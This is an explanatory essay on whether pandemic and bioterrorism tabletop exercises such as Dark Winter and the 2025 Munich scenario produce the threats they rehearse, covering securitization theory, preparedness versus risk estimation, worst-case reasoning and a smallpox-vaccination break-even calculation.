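# Do Biological Attack Exercises Produce the Threats They Rehearse? Preparedness, Pandemic Scenarios and AI Biorisk Tests

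## What are these exercises, and what would it mean for one to produce a threat?

Biological attack exercises are rehearsals in which officials and experts respond to an invented outbreak. In February 2025, fourteen senior people from government, industry and research took part in one at the Munich Security Conference, which ran it with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit in Washington. They watched a fictional news report, set on 15 July 2026, about a disease spreading in the invented country of Ankovia. There were 54,712 cases and 821 deaths in thirteen countries, and investigators suspected a deliberate release. Later the players learned that extremists had engineered the virus with the help of AI tools. By the final session, set in August 2027, more than 60 million people had died. In *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025) reported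 as their first finding that this fictional pandemic was plausible and deserved action soon.

American officials and experts have staged such rehearsals since the late 1990s. The best known is Dark Winter, held in June 2001, three months before September 11, which imagined a smallpox attack on the United States. Clade X followed in 2018, and such exercises are still held regularly. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants in all, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. No biological attack on the scale of these scenarios has ever happened. Some anthropologists, geographers and security scholars argue that the rehearsals help produce the threat they are meant only to prepare for. The people who run them answer that they expose real weaknesses while there is time to fix them. Both views could be right, depending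 on what "produce the threat" means.

### How a tabletop exercise works

Munich was a tabletop exercise, a staged discussion in which people play decision-makers responding to an invented crisis. The scenario is the invented sequence of events and the assumptions built into it. Players discuss what they would do, without moving any actual vaccines or hospital beds. Controllers, or facilitators in smaller exercises, run the event, keeping time and introducing new information ("injects") at set moments. The Munich story advanced in three "moves", jumping four weeks after the first and a year after the second. In the script of *Dark Winter* (2001), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, controllers play deputies and assistants to a mock National Security Council. They brief the whole table, give individual players memos on matters within their own jobs, and show video news clips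 at five points. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report, which lists strengths and faults and ideally leads to a plan for fixing the faults.

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency defines the official terms for exercises in *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). Its definition of a tabletop exercise includes finding areas for improvement and achieving "changes in perceptions about plans, policies, or procedures". An acknowledged purpose of these exercises is therefore to change people's minds, though about plans rather than enemies.

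Planners set the objectives early and then write a scenario to test them. Some games let the players' choices change what happens next, but in a scripted tabletop the planners write in a successful attack so that the players have something to discuss. The players can learn who would call whom, and that two agencies are each relying on the other to find the vaccine, but not how likely such an attack is.

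In a field drill, people carry out the response instead of describing it. Between January and June 2026, health authorities sent actors posing as bird flu patients, unannounced, into 69 emergency departments, urgent care centres and clinics in New Jersey, New York and the US Virgin Islands. In 73 drills, staff screened for symptoms 93.2% of the time but asked about exposure to bird flu only 9.6% of the time, according to CIDRAP's *Using fake avian flu patients, researchers show need for faster action*, a report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service. In a tabletop exercise, most of those clinicians would presumably have said they would ask about exposure.

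A mathematical model of an epidemic has no players. It calculates how many people fall ill, given assumed values such as the reproduction number (R), the average number of people one infected person infects. Tabletop exercises use models to produce their figures. Analysts at the consulting firm Deloitte built the model for the Munich exercise, whose final toll was 60,206,021 deaths. The figure is exact because it was calculated from assumptions about a fictional virus, and its exactness does not show how good those assumptions are. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's current web page on its *Dark Winter* exercise opens with a notice that the scenario and the modelling inputs were both fictional.

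In red-teaming, people play the adversary to find out what an attacker could do. The test does not assume that the attack would succeed, so it can come out negative. RAND (2024), for example, compared plans for biological attacks that people drew up with and without AI language models, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were. That result applies only to the models of that time. A tabletop exercise on the same subject could not have produced it, because the players would have been given a successful attack as their starting point.

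### The case for rehearsing

Defenders of these exercises argue that major emergencies are too rare for a local health department to learn from experience alone, and that a rehearsal lets it make mistakes where they do no harm. They can argue this without thinking that an attack is near. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, describe 31 tabletop exercises, each two to eight hours long, that they and their partners ran with health departments in thirteen US states between 2003 and 2006. The departments contributed only staff time, but designing the exercises cost money, and the federal health department funded two of the four projects.

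An afternoon of discussion was enough to reveal the same problems in nearly every department. Officials did not know who should collect or transport laboratory samples, and in a few places the police were surprised to learn that the job was theirs. Many departments had no reliable way to reach doctors outside hospitals. Modest questioning also exposed weaknesses in plans for extra treatment sites. One participant had tents and beds ready, but "we just don't have pop-up people to staff them".

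Dausey and colleagues did not test whether anyone then fixed the problems, because they never exercised the same department twice. They had the impression that departments grew more capable over the years, but their study was not designed to test this. Much of the research has a similar limit. Ten of the fifteen articles in the review *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* describe a single exercise.

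Occasionally a real event follows an exercise closely enough to give better evidence. On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The city's health services had held two mass-casualty exercises that March. For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed health staff who had responded. Staff who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared than those who hadn't, and in interviews they described practical benefits, such as knowing the new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. Skryabina and colleagues call this strong objective evidence. That is generous, because the survey had only 86 replies, seven of them from people who had responded to other attacks, and it measured how prepared staff felt rather than how patients fared. Their testimony is still some evidence, since they had taken part in a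 real response.

A critic can accept all of this. The health departments in the American study had the same problems whether the invented disease was smallpox, botulism or pandemic influenza, which suggests that a scenario about an ordinary epidemic would have exposed most of the faults just as well. An attack scenario does give the police and the intelligence services a reason to take part, and defenders can fairly say that a flu scenario might not. But critics mainly object to what else people take away from rehearsing an attack.

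### Securitization and enactment

Much of the criticism draws on two ideas from social theory. The first, securitization, is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues in Copenhagen developed the concept in the 1990s. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates it by comparing road traffic with terrorism. Crashes kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet most societies tolerate crashes, while governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war. The number of deaths cannot explain this difference, so the explanation must lie in how people present and receive the two dangers.

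The theory borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some utterances do things as well as describe them. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, is part of getting married. Declaring something a threat to survival can likewise change what a government may do about it, but only if the relevant audience agrees. Buzan and Wæver's definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), makes a shared understanding within a political community part of the concept. If the audience rejects the claim, there has been only what E-IR's *Securitisation Theory* calls a "securitising move". This condition is useful because it means that a claim of securitization can be wrong. The label also doesn't imply that the danger is imaginary. Some critics of the Copenhagen scholars want the climate crisis securitized because they think it is so dire.

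Enactment is the bolder claim that a practice such as a test or a drill helps bring about the thing it describes. Shoppers who stock up on toilet paper because they expect a shortage can empty the shelves and cause one, but carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain. Since only some precautions affect what they guard against, anyone who says that biological exercises enact their threats must explain how the rehearsal changes the danger.

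### Three senses of producing a threat

An exercise might produce a threat by making people believe in it, by creating budgets, institutions and careers that depend on it, or by making an actual attack more likely. People easily confuse these senses, but evidence for one is rarely evidence for another.

A change in belief is the easiest effect to look for, and some organisers openly aim for it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says the lessons of its *Clade X* exercise will educate senior leaders and the general public, and it distinguishes the exercise from tabletop exercises that test one organisation's protocols. Nearly 150 guests watched it, and anyone could follow the livestream. Good evidence that an exercise changed beliefs would be surveys of players and viewers before and after, compared with surveys of similar people who did not see it, or decisions that officials attributed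 to the exercise. The claim fails if opinions did not change or if the audience dismissed the scenario. It also fails if the players were already convinced when they arrived, which is quite possible when organisers choose whom to invite.

A change of belief also doesn't show that the new belief is true. The plausibility finding from Munich came from a discussion among people who had been given the attack as a premise. Their expertise gives their opinion some weight, but the discussion did not test that premise. Critics want such testing done separately. The bioweapons scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, according to Pandora Report's *Biodefense Goes Local, H5N1 Hits Mink Farms, and AI Reshapes Bioweapons Risk* (2026), has called for threat assessments that use stronger empirical evidence and consider the whole process of developing a weapon.

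Budgets and institutions are easy to document, but it is also easy to read too much into them. A law passed a year after an exercise is weak evidence that the exercise led to it. Budget requests, hearing transcripts or internal memos that give the exercise as the reason for spending would be better evidence. It would be stronger still if spending rose where officials had held exercises and stayed flat in comparable places where they had not. Any other cause that explains the spending equally well counts against the claim, and in the United States actual disasters are an obvious candidate. *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), published by ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, credits the lessons of September 11 for the bioterrorism and vaccine-procurement laws of 2002 and 2004, and adds Hurricane Katrina as a cause of the 2006 act that established the agency's own leadership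 post. The document is an anniversary tribute rather than a history, but anyone who argues that exercises were the main cause still has to explain why the disasters would not have been enough.

An agency that an exercise helped to create may later justify itself by other work, so dependence needs its own evidence. Strong evidence would be a case in which the estimated danger fell but the old scenario stayed in use because of the budget or the people paid from it. Careers are especially hard to interpret. Margaret Hamburg, a former health commissioner of New York City, played the health secretary in Dark Winter and again in Clade X seventeen years later. Tara O'Toole helped to design Dark Winter and played the homeland security secretary in Clade X, having held a senior post in that department between the two exercises. This overlap could equally reflect a group sustained by its own scenarios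 or a small field in which few people have the right experience.

The most serious charge against an exercise is that it makes a real attack more likely, which requires that it somehow influence or help an attacker. A published scenario might give somebody the idea. The defensive research that follows an exercise might put dangerous materials and skills into more hands. Or a foreign government might watch the preparations, fail to tell whether they are defensive, and begin a weapons programme. Critical Legal Thinking describes this last pattern, known as the security dilemma. Evidence for any of these would have to come from an attacker's writings, a criminal investigation or the archives of a weapons programme, and it would have to identify the exercise or the work that grew out of it. Records showing that the attacker had the motive and the means before the exercise would count against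 the charge. Years without an attack are weak evidence either way, because attacks are so rare that their probability could double or halve without anyone noticing for decades.

A resemblance between an attack and an earlier exercise is also not enough to show that the exercise produced the attack. One of the two Manchester exercises in March 2017 used a scenario of a suicide bombing and a gun attack at the city's airport. Less than eight weeks later, a suicide bomber attacked a concert at the Manchester Arena. Suicide bombers had struck Brussels airport in 2016, and that attack could explain why the planners chose their scenario, without any link between the exercise and the Arena bomber.

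## How does preparing for an attack differ from estimating its risk?

A life insurer can estimate roughly how many of its customers will die next year, though not which ones, because it has records of earlier deaths. Public health departments similarly count illnesses and accidents across a large population, look for patterns and try to bring the numbers down. Nobody can estimate the risk of a mass biological attack on an American city this way, because there has never been one. Andrew Lakoff, a sociologist at the University of Southern California, and his co-author Stephen Collier argue that officials responded with a different way of reasoning, which Lakoff and Collier call preparedness.

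### Reasoning without a record

According to Lakoff's *Preparing for the Next Emergency* (2007), preparedness becomes attractive where insurance stops working. It typically deals with events whose probability nobody can calculate but whose consequences could be catastrophic. For example, government biodefence experts who met in 1999 agreed unanimously that smallpox was the main biological threat to address. According to Lakoff's *Unprepared* (2017), they chose it because the virus is deadly and contagious and the United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, not because an attack was likely. Donald Henderson, the epidemiologist who led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, said that the likelihood of an attack was small, "but were it to occur it would be a real catastrophe".

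Once officials have picked a threat this way, they need a way to prepare for it. *Preparedness Indicators* (Lakoff, 2022) describes a "kit" that nuclear war planners put together in the 1950s and others later applied to hurricanes and epidemics. Officials list what each agency would have to do in the emergency, then act out the emergency to see whether the agencies could do it. They assess the results and spend the next year working on the gaps they found.

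Exercises also affect the people who take part. Lakoff (2008), in *The generic biothreat, or, how we became unprepared*, argues that scenario-based exercises produced knowledge about weaknesses in the response and created a sense of urgency without an actual event. Urgency mattered because many security officials in the late 1990s doubted that the threat was credible, and nuclear proliferation, the Y2K computer bug and the rise of China were competing for their attention. Cultural Anthropology's companion page to the article, which has the same title, quotes Lakoff as writing that the exercise functioned "to authorize knowledge claims in the absence of actual events".

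Since the attack is a premise of the exercise, those claims can only be about the response. A player who has spent two days watching the vaccine run out may still go home feeling that an attack is more likely. The feeling has some basis, since attackers can look for weak targets, though they also need a motive and the means. Lakoff describes how officials came to treat as urgent something they could neither observe nor count. His claim is about their beliefs and the institutions that followed from them, and he doesn't say that anyone made up the danger of smallpox.

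### Vital systems and the generic biothreat

Preparedness also differs from ordinary public health because it aims to protect the interlinked systems that collective life depends on, such as transport, electricity and water. In *Vital Systems Security*, Collier and Lakoff (2015) trace this aim to the early twentieth century, when planners noticed how far that dependence had grown. They call the effort to make such systems less vulnerable "vital systems security". In *The Government of Emergency* (2021), they argue that officials working through the Depression, the Second World War and the Cold War came to see the whole nation as a complex of vital, vulnerable systems.

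In *Succeeding through Failure*, an interview with the anthropologist Joanne Nucho, Lakoff gives the example of governments closing schools and businesses early in the COVID-19 pandemic to "flatten the curve". He says the goal was to spread the cases over a longer period so that they would not overwhelm hospitals, rather than to reduce the total number of cases. The vital system was the hospital system. People benefit when hospitals keep working, but a policy that protects hospitals does not address why some people are more likely to end up in one.

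Lakoff had made the same point about Hurricane Katrina in an essay for the SSRC, an American social science research council. Someone who treats the disaster as a failure of preparedness will look at evacuation plans, the electrical grid and spare hospital capacity, but not at the poverty rate or the number of people without health insurance. Lakoff suspects that poverty and lack of insurance helped turn the hurricane into a catastrophe. *The Securitization of American Public Health*, from Columbia's Center for Public Health Systems, says that the emphasis on security threats came at the expense of the basic infrastructure the country needed for COVID-19. That is a stronger claim than Lakoff's, because a method can ignore poverty without taking money away from the people who work on it.

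The "generic biothreat" in Lakoff's title comes from thinking about systems. A hospital needs beds and staff whether a virus came from a farm or a terrorist, so planners can prepare for both at once. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had worked on this principle, which it called all-hazards planning, since its founding in the late 1970s. Its planners reasoned that floods, earthquakes, industrial accidents and enemy attacks all require early warning, communication with the public and coordination between agencies. The World Health Organization (WHO) similarly broadened its disease regulations in 2005. They had covered yellow fever, cholera and plague, and the revision introduced a general category, the "public health emergency of international concern", which can apply to a natural or deliberate outbreak.

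Preparations for an attack can also help against natural outbreaks. This is mostly a good use of money, and it supports the case for attack exercises. If a frightening smallpox scenario persuades a legislature to pay for laboratories, they will also be useful in the next flu season. Some purchases are much more specific, such as a stockpile of smallpox vaccine, which does nothing against influenza. Ken Alibek, a former leader of the Soviet biological weapons programme, told Congress in October 2001 that vaccines were poor protection against bioterrorism because the government would have to know in advance which disease to vaccinate against. He wanted more money for treatments.

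Using one system to prepare for both natural outbreaks and attacks also makes it harder to tell when worry about attacks is excessive, because every natural epidemic appears to confirm the need for the whole system, including the parts that only an attack would require.

### Two influenza scares

Two American flu programmes, thirty years apart, illustrate the change that Lakoff describes. In 1976, two army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus similar to the one then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that it had infected more than 200 soldiers and was passing from person to person, as Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. The government decided to vaccinate the whole population. A senior health official warned in a memo that a million people could die within the year, and the government appropriated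 $135 million, according to a report by Emory University (2003). More than 40 million Americans had the injection that autumn. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine raised the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disorder that can cause paralysis, and the government stopped the programme on 16 December.

By 2005 the worry was H5N1 bird flu, which was devastating poultry flocks and had killed some people but did not spread easily between them. That November President Bush announced a $7 billion strategy. According to *Heading off the next pandemic*, the money was for vaccines, antiviral drugs and domestic preparedness, among other things. Federal officials also added equipment for respiratory outbreaks to the national stockpile and gave local health agencies money to prepare. The government spent much of its effort in 2005 on being able to withstand an epidemic, whereas in 1976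 it had tried to stop one from happening.

Lakoff's 2008 article includes the 1976 scare in its history of how preparedness came to be used alongside prevention, and the two programmes fit that history. But the 1976 officials had samples of a virus that was already spreading between people, so they could order a vaccine against it. The strain feared in 2005 did not exist yet, so nobody could have vaccinated the country against it. This alone could explain much of the difference between the programmes, even if officials reasoned the same way both times.

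In 1976, officials had no laboratory test that could predict how deadly the new virus would be, and the common belief that a major change in the flu virus occurred about once a decade rested on thin evidence. The WHO looked at the same outbreak and recommended waiting. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, attributes this to the limited ability of WHO member states to produce vaccine. The United States had factories that could make it, so mass vaccination was a real option there, unlike in most countries.

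### Three ways to act on one outbreak

In *Preemption, precaution, preparedness* (2010), the geographer Ben Anderson separates how people make a future seem real from how they then act on it. They can calculate it, producing numbers and graphs. They can imagine it, as British government planners did when they wrote four stories about life after climate change, with artists' impressions. Or they can perform it, as the players did in Dark Winter, where they experienced the future as stress, excitement or boredom. An exercise often combines all three, with a model for the death toll, a written story and people acting it out.

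Anderson describes three "logics" for acting on the future: precaution, pre-emption and preparedness. They are easiest to tell apart when applied to a single case. Suppose a new strain of bird flu has killed poultry on several farms and infected a few workers, but has not yet spread between people.

Precaution means acting once somebody has identified a particular threat, even if the science is uncertain, and before the damage becomes irreversible. Here the government might kill the flocks and ban the sale of live birds. People would argue about whether this was proportionate, because farmers would lose their living over a virus that may never adapt to humans. Anderson thinks critics should ask whose lives a measure protects and who pays for it, instead of condemning all action on behalf of the future.

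A government following the logic of pre-emption would have acted before the strain appeared. In Anderson's account, pre-emptive action makes something new happen in order to get ahead of a threat that has not yet formed. His main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but he also lists the creation of new viruses as part of disease control. Scientists might, for instance, make a strain not yet found in nature to study it before it turns up on a farm.

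A government preparing for an attack assumes that the virus has already reached the cities. It checks whether hospitals have enough staff, whether food deliveries would continue and who has the authority to close schools. These checks are meant to limit the harm an outbreak does, and they don't make one less likely.

Preparing for an attack and estimating its risk could add to the danger in different ways. A virus that scientists make to estimate the risk can escape from the laboratory or be stolen, while a preparedness exercise that produces a list of missing hospital beds creates no comparable way for an epidemic to start.

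In practice the logics mix, and even Anderson does not always distinguish them. Early in the article he says Western states killed birds "to prepare for avian flu", though by his own later definition this was precaution, since the aim was to prevent the outbreak.

### The case for an estimate

The House Committee on Government Reform's *Combating Terrorism* (2002) records a congressional hearing held on 12 October 2001, a month after September 11, as anthrax cases were coming to light in Florida. Four witnesses discussed the alternative to planning for the worst case. Christopher Shays, who chaired the hearing, compared bioterrorism to living on a flood plain. He said that anyone whose planning was dominated by the worst case "would spend every day sitting on the roof in a raincoat", while sensible residents plan for the flood that comes every ten or twenty years.

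Raymond Decker of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended combining three assessments. A threat assessment looks at who might attack and at their intentions, capabilities and past activity. A vulnerability assessment looks for weaknesses they could exploit, such as a car park too close to a building. A criticality assessment identifies what most needs protecting. Decker warned that when officials know little about the threat, they may fall back on worst-case scenarios. Those scenarios focus on vulnerabilities, which are almost unlimited, so a government that tried to fix them all would exhaust its resources.

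In Decker's terms, a tabletop exercise is mainly a vulnerability assessment. Even an excellent exercise can leave the other two kinds of assessment undone, as often happened. Decker's office first recommended in 1999 that the FBI assess the chemical and biological agents that domestic terrorists might use, but the FBI had still not finished that assessment.

John Parachini of the research organisation RAND came closer to giving an estimate. He said a mass biological attack was a remote possibility, because even states had found such weapons very difficult to develop and use, and terrorists had readily turned to explosives instead. He knew of only two terrorist groups that had used biological weapons, the Rajneeshee cult in 1984 and Aum Shinrikyo in Japan about a decade later, and neither had caused as many casualties as ordinary bombs regularly do. "Too often we envision what we fear", he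 told the committee, without considering how the other side thinks. He did think small attacks were possible. The anthrax letters of that autumn killed five people, which fits his judgement quite well.

However, two cases are far too few to calculate a rate, and Parachini himself said that history is an imperfect guide. The September 11 attacks had just shown this. Decker also conceded that the government might never have enough information on all threats, so a defender of preparedness can reply that a risk estimate is no help if nobody can make one.

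Even a loose estimate of risk can help. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people and experts put its probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year. (These numbers are invented.) The expected toll, which is the probability multiplied by the harm, is then between 10 and 1,000 deaths a year. That range is too wide to set a budget, but it shows that a programme that would have to save 5,000 lives a year to be worth its cost is not worth funding, even at the highest probability. Deciding how much weight to give the worst outcome is harder, and requires more than calculating an expected toll.

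Unlike risk estimation, preparedness has no built-in limit. Lakoff writes that the answer to "are we prepared?" is inevitably no, because an exercise can always find another gap. In his conversation with Nucho, he says that preparedness "succeeds even when it fails", since people respond to a failure by calling for more exercises and better warning systems. Planners can set a target, such as enough vaccine for every resident, and stop when they reach it, but it is difficult to defend one target over another without some idea of how likely the event is.

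### Where rehearsal and calculation overlap

The contrast between imagining a catastrophe and calculating its probability is less sharp than some writers suggest. The anthropologist Frédéric Keck argues in *Biosecurity Practices in Laboratories and Museums* that biosecurity relies on imagining an imminent catastrophe rather than calculating probabilities, because nobody can work out the chance of a new virus from the number of pigs and chickens on the planet. Yet in one of his own examples, people rehearse for an event whose approximate frequency they know. The musée du quai Branly in Paris stands beside the Seine, where people expect a major flood about once a century, and every year its staff practise moving the collection out of storage.

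Insurers use imagined events to calculate probabilities. Anderson describes a model from the company Risk Management Solutions that generates about 2,000 possible pandemics, which vary in how contagious and deadly the virus is, where it starts and how governments respond. The company uses data from real epidemics to construct them, then estimates the losses across the whole set and the chance that losses will exceed a given amount. Similar models exist for terrorism, but the modellers have much less history to draw on and must rely more on judgement.

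Collier (2008), in *Enacting catastrophe*, traces a technique he calls enactment from planning for nuclear attack in the late 1940s, through models of natural hazards, to terrorism risk assessment. Enactment here means simulating an event to learn about it, and the term does not imply that the simulation helps bring the event about. Experts in all these fields were trying to estimate the likelihood and consequences of possible catastrophes. A risk estimate can therefore use an imagined attack, with the important difference that the evidence comes from a simulation instead of from records.

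Even when records exist, people may not use them to estimate risk. The designers of Dark Winter studied 34 European smallpox outbreaks. By Lakoff's account, they based their scenario on an outbreak whose rate of spread would produce a cascading crisis, rather than on the most likely rate. They wanted the history to make the scenario believable.

Official language can hide the difference between preparing for an attack and estimating its risk. In 2005 the Department of Homeland Security chose fifteen disaster scenarios and called them "the foundation for a risk-based approach". Lakoff wrote for the SSRC that the department chose them because they were plausible and catastrophic in scale. Neither criterion shows how likely a scenario is. The list included both a flu pandemic, which had happened three times in the twentieth century, and a nuclear detonation, which no terrorist had ever carried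 out.

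## When does it make sense to plan for the worst case?

The American sociologist Lee Clarke calls reasoning from the odds probabilistic thinking and reasoning from the consequences possibilistic thinking. He thinks it is reasonable to do both, as airline passengers do when they know that their plane will almost certainly land safely but still worry about what would happen if something went badly wrong. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) argues that people should think about the worst case more often than they do. The experts who picked smallpox in 1999 were already using possibilistic thinking, since they chose it because an attack would be a catastrophe, however unlikely.

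Clarke wants possibilistic thinking to supplement probability, not replace it. The main reason, given in his later article *Possibilistic thinking*, is that there are too few large disasters to show a meaningful distribution. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he points out that Chernobyl and September 11 were each improbable at any given time, and asks who would now say that people should have ignored them. The question is a little unfair, because people looking back see the improbable disasters that happened and overlook the many that did not.

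Clarke's example of life insurance is better. Customers will probably not die this year, but most people think it irresponsible for a parent to have no cover. Buyers knowingly pay more than their average loss to protect their families from ruin, which supports his argument. But nobody would pay $100,000 a year for $100,000 of cover. Customers can think only about the worst case because the insurer has already worked out how likely it is and set the price to match.

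Frank Furedi, a sociologist at the University of Kent, thinks that in practice people lose sight of how likely a threat is. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), he argues that people who ask what could possibly go wrong will conclude that everything could, and will then start to treat the possible as likely. He thinks this habit also makes them feel helpless. They can't counter a threat they don't understand, so officials who call a threat unknowable make it seem more powerful. In his view, terrorists then have to do very little to frighten a society that has already imagined the worst.

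Furedi's main example, apart from terrorism, is the millennium bug. In the late 1990s experts warned that computers would mistake the year 2000 for 1900. Some forecasters predicted famine or social collapse, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem. Furedi concludes that precaution mainly turned a technical fault into an apocalyptic threat. But the New Year would also have passed quietly if the repairs had worked. Furedi does not compare firms or countries that spent heavily with those that spent little, which would help to settle the question. His evidence about fear is also weak, because he relies on speeches and strategy documents, which show how officials talked but not how frightened people became. Clarke says that more than fifty years of disaster research has found that panic is very rare, though that research is about how people behave during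 a disaster rather than after years of warnings about one.

Clarke himself has given a good example of what worries Furedi. *Short Cuts*, in the London Review of Books, quotes him as saying that it was "not a question of if but of when" terrorists would detonate a nuclear device. That is a forecast, and the horror of a nuclear explosion is not evidence for it. Furedi's article opens with a similar forecast, a 2008 warning to Congress that a biological attack on the United States was likely by 2013. No large attack came. The two sociologists' stated positions are fairly close, since Clarke never recommends ignoring the odds, but they disagree about whether people can keep the odds in mind once they have imagined the worst.

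### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001 the director of the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan shortly before September 11. The journalist Ron Suskind describes the briefing in his book *The One Percent Doctrine*. By his account, Cheney said that if there was even a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a bomb, the government had to respond as though it were certain. Cheney added that the response mattered, rather than the analysis.

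Treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty multiplies the expected loss by a hundred. Suppose the bomb would kill 100,000 people. At a probability of 1 percent, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, so a response that killed 5,000 people would be expected to take more lives than it saved. If the bomb were certain, the same response would seem justified. The exaggeration hardly matters for a small step such as questioning the scientists, which would be worth doing in either case.

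According to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Suskind wrote that Cheney extended this reasoning to Saddam Hussein's Iraq. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron discusses the result in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, his London Review of Books review of a book by the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein. Sunstein objects that the doctrine ignores the downsides of the response, including "substitute risks", the new hazards created by trying to remove an old one. Waldron applies this to the invasion, which led to the deaths of tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis, while the weapons turned out not to exist. He also says that very few of the people who sincerely thought Iraq might have such weapons would have put the chance as low as 1 percent. They could therefore have justified serious concern without Cheney's rule. Their more harmful mistake was to give too little weight to what a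 war would do.

People who apply the rule can also choose which catastrophes to apply it to. In *The one per cent doctrine*, Bertram (2008) observes that the US government reserved it for military and terrorist threats and did not treat climate change as a certainty. In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) argues that worst-case thinking can justify a policy or its opposite, because both action and inaction could lead to disaster. If the US did not invade Iraq, Saddam might have used weapons he was suspected of having, but an invasion might have destabilised the Middle East.

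### Expected loss and maximin

To compare two policies by expected loss, an official multiplies the harm of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each policy, and chooses the policy with the smaller total. This method fails if nobody knows the probabilities, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

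When probabilities are unknown, one approach is to treat every outcome as equally likely. If the list contains "attack" and "no attack", the chance of an attack is one half. Splitting "attack" into "smallpox attack" and "anthrax attack" raises it to two thirds, although the actual risk has not changed. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this principle "essentially arbitrary".

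Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that unknown probabilities are a problem, because one can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about strangers and mysterious noises. People can always produce a number if pressed, but they may have no good reason to act on it.

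An official who follows the maximin rule chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without considering probabilities. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. An official following maximin would choose B. Someone who knew that the chance of the bullet was one in ten million might reasonably take A, but most people who had no idea of the odds would happily give up the extra $50.

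That example is easy because so little is at stake on the other side. The philosopher John Rawls, who made the rule famous in his work on justice, said it was most plausible when the probabilities were unknown, the chooser cared very little about the gains given up, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. British emergency planners do something similar when they prepare for a "reasonable worst case". But as Sunstein notes, dismissing a threat as unrealistic involves a judgement about its probability, so even maximin requires some judgement of that kind.

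When Rawls's conditions don't hold, following maximin can lead to strange choices. In another of Sunstein's examples, allowing a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or might lose $10 million. A government following maximin would ban it, giving up the chance of the larger gain to avoid a loss it could easily afford.

Economists have often objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks this is wrong when the odds are unknown, because the objection relies on comparing a small chance of disaster with a large chance of gain. The objection does hold against someone who follows the rule despite knowing that the chance of disaster is small.

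Maximin also requires a definite worst case, and for many threats there isn't one. Clarke had expected Hurricane Katrina to be even worse than it was, and concluded that "worst cases can always be worse". The planner of a smallpox scenario can always add another city, so the worst case in the plan depends partly on where the planner decides to stop.

### Vaccinating a country against smallpox

The live virus in the smallpox vaccine, a relative of smallpox, occasionally causes fatal complications. A government that vaccinated its whole population as a precaution would therefore kill some people whether or not an attack came.

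In *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine, Bozzette, Boer and colleagues (2003) estimated that vaccinating health workers and the general public in advance would cause 482 deaths in the United States. That is roughly 1.7 deaths per million residents, based on a population of about 290 million at the time.

Suppose an attack would kill a million unvaccinated people, and vaccinating beforehand would save all of them. If the probability of an attack is *p*, the expected number of deaths without vaccination is *p* × 1,000,000, while vaccination causes 482 deaths whether or not there is an attack. The two are equal when *p* is 482 divided by 1,000,000, which is about 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,075. If an attack is more likely than that, vaccination is expected to prevent more deaths than it causes. For an attack that would kill 10,000 people,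 the break-even probability is a hundred times higher, about 4.8 percent, or 1 in 21.

The table compares what someone would choose under each rule if the chance of an attack were 1 percent.

| Deaths if nobody is vaccinated | Break-even probability | Expected loss | One percent doctrine | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,075 | Vaccinate | Vaccinate | Vaccinate |
| 10,000 | 1 in 21 | Don't vaccinate | Vaccinate | Vaccinate |

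For the smaller attack, a 1 percent chance means an expected loss of 100 lives, so vaccination would kill 482 people to save 100 on average. Under maximin, the government would still vaccinate even if the attack would kill only 483 people and had almost no chance of happening, because 482 deaths are fewer than 483.

Players in an exercise such as Dark Winter see only what happens when the attack comes. The 482 vaccine deaths look trivial beside a million smallpox deaths, but in a year with no attack they would be the only deaths. Americans had already seen something like this with the swine flu vaccine of 1976.

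With a break-even figure, even a loose estimate of the probability may be enough to make a decision. Suppose, as an invented example, that experts could agree only on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. The whole range lies above the break-even point for the million-death attack and below the one for the smaller attack, so officials would vaccinate against the first and not the second. Sunstein recommends this kind of analysis when uncertainty has limits. It would not help if experts could not offer even a range.

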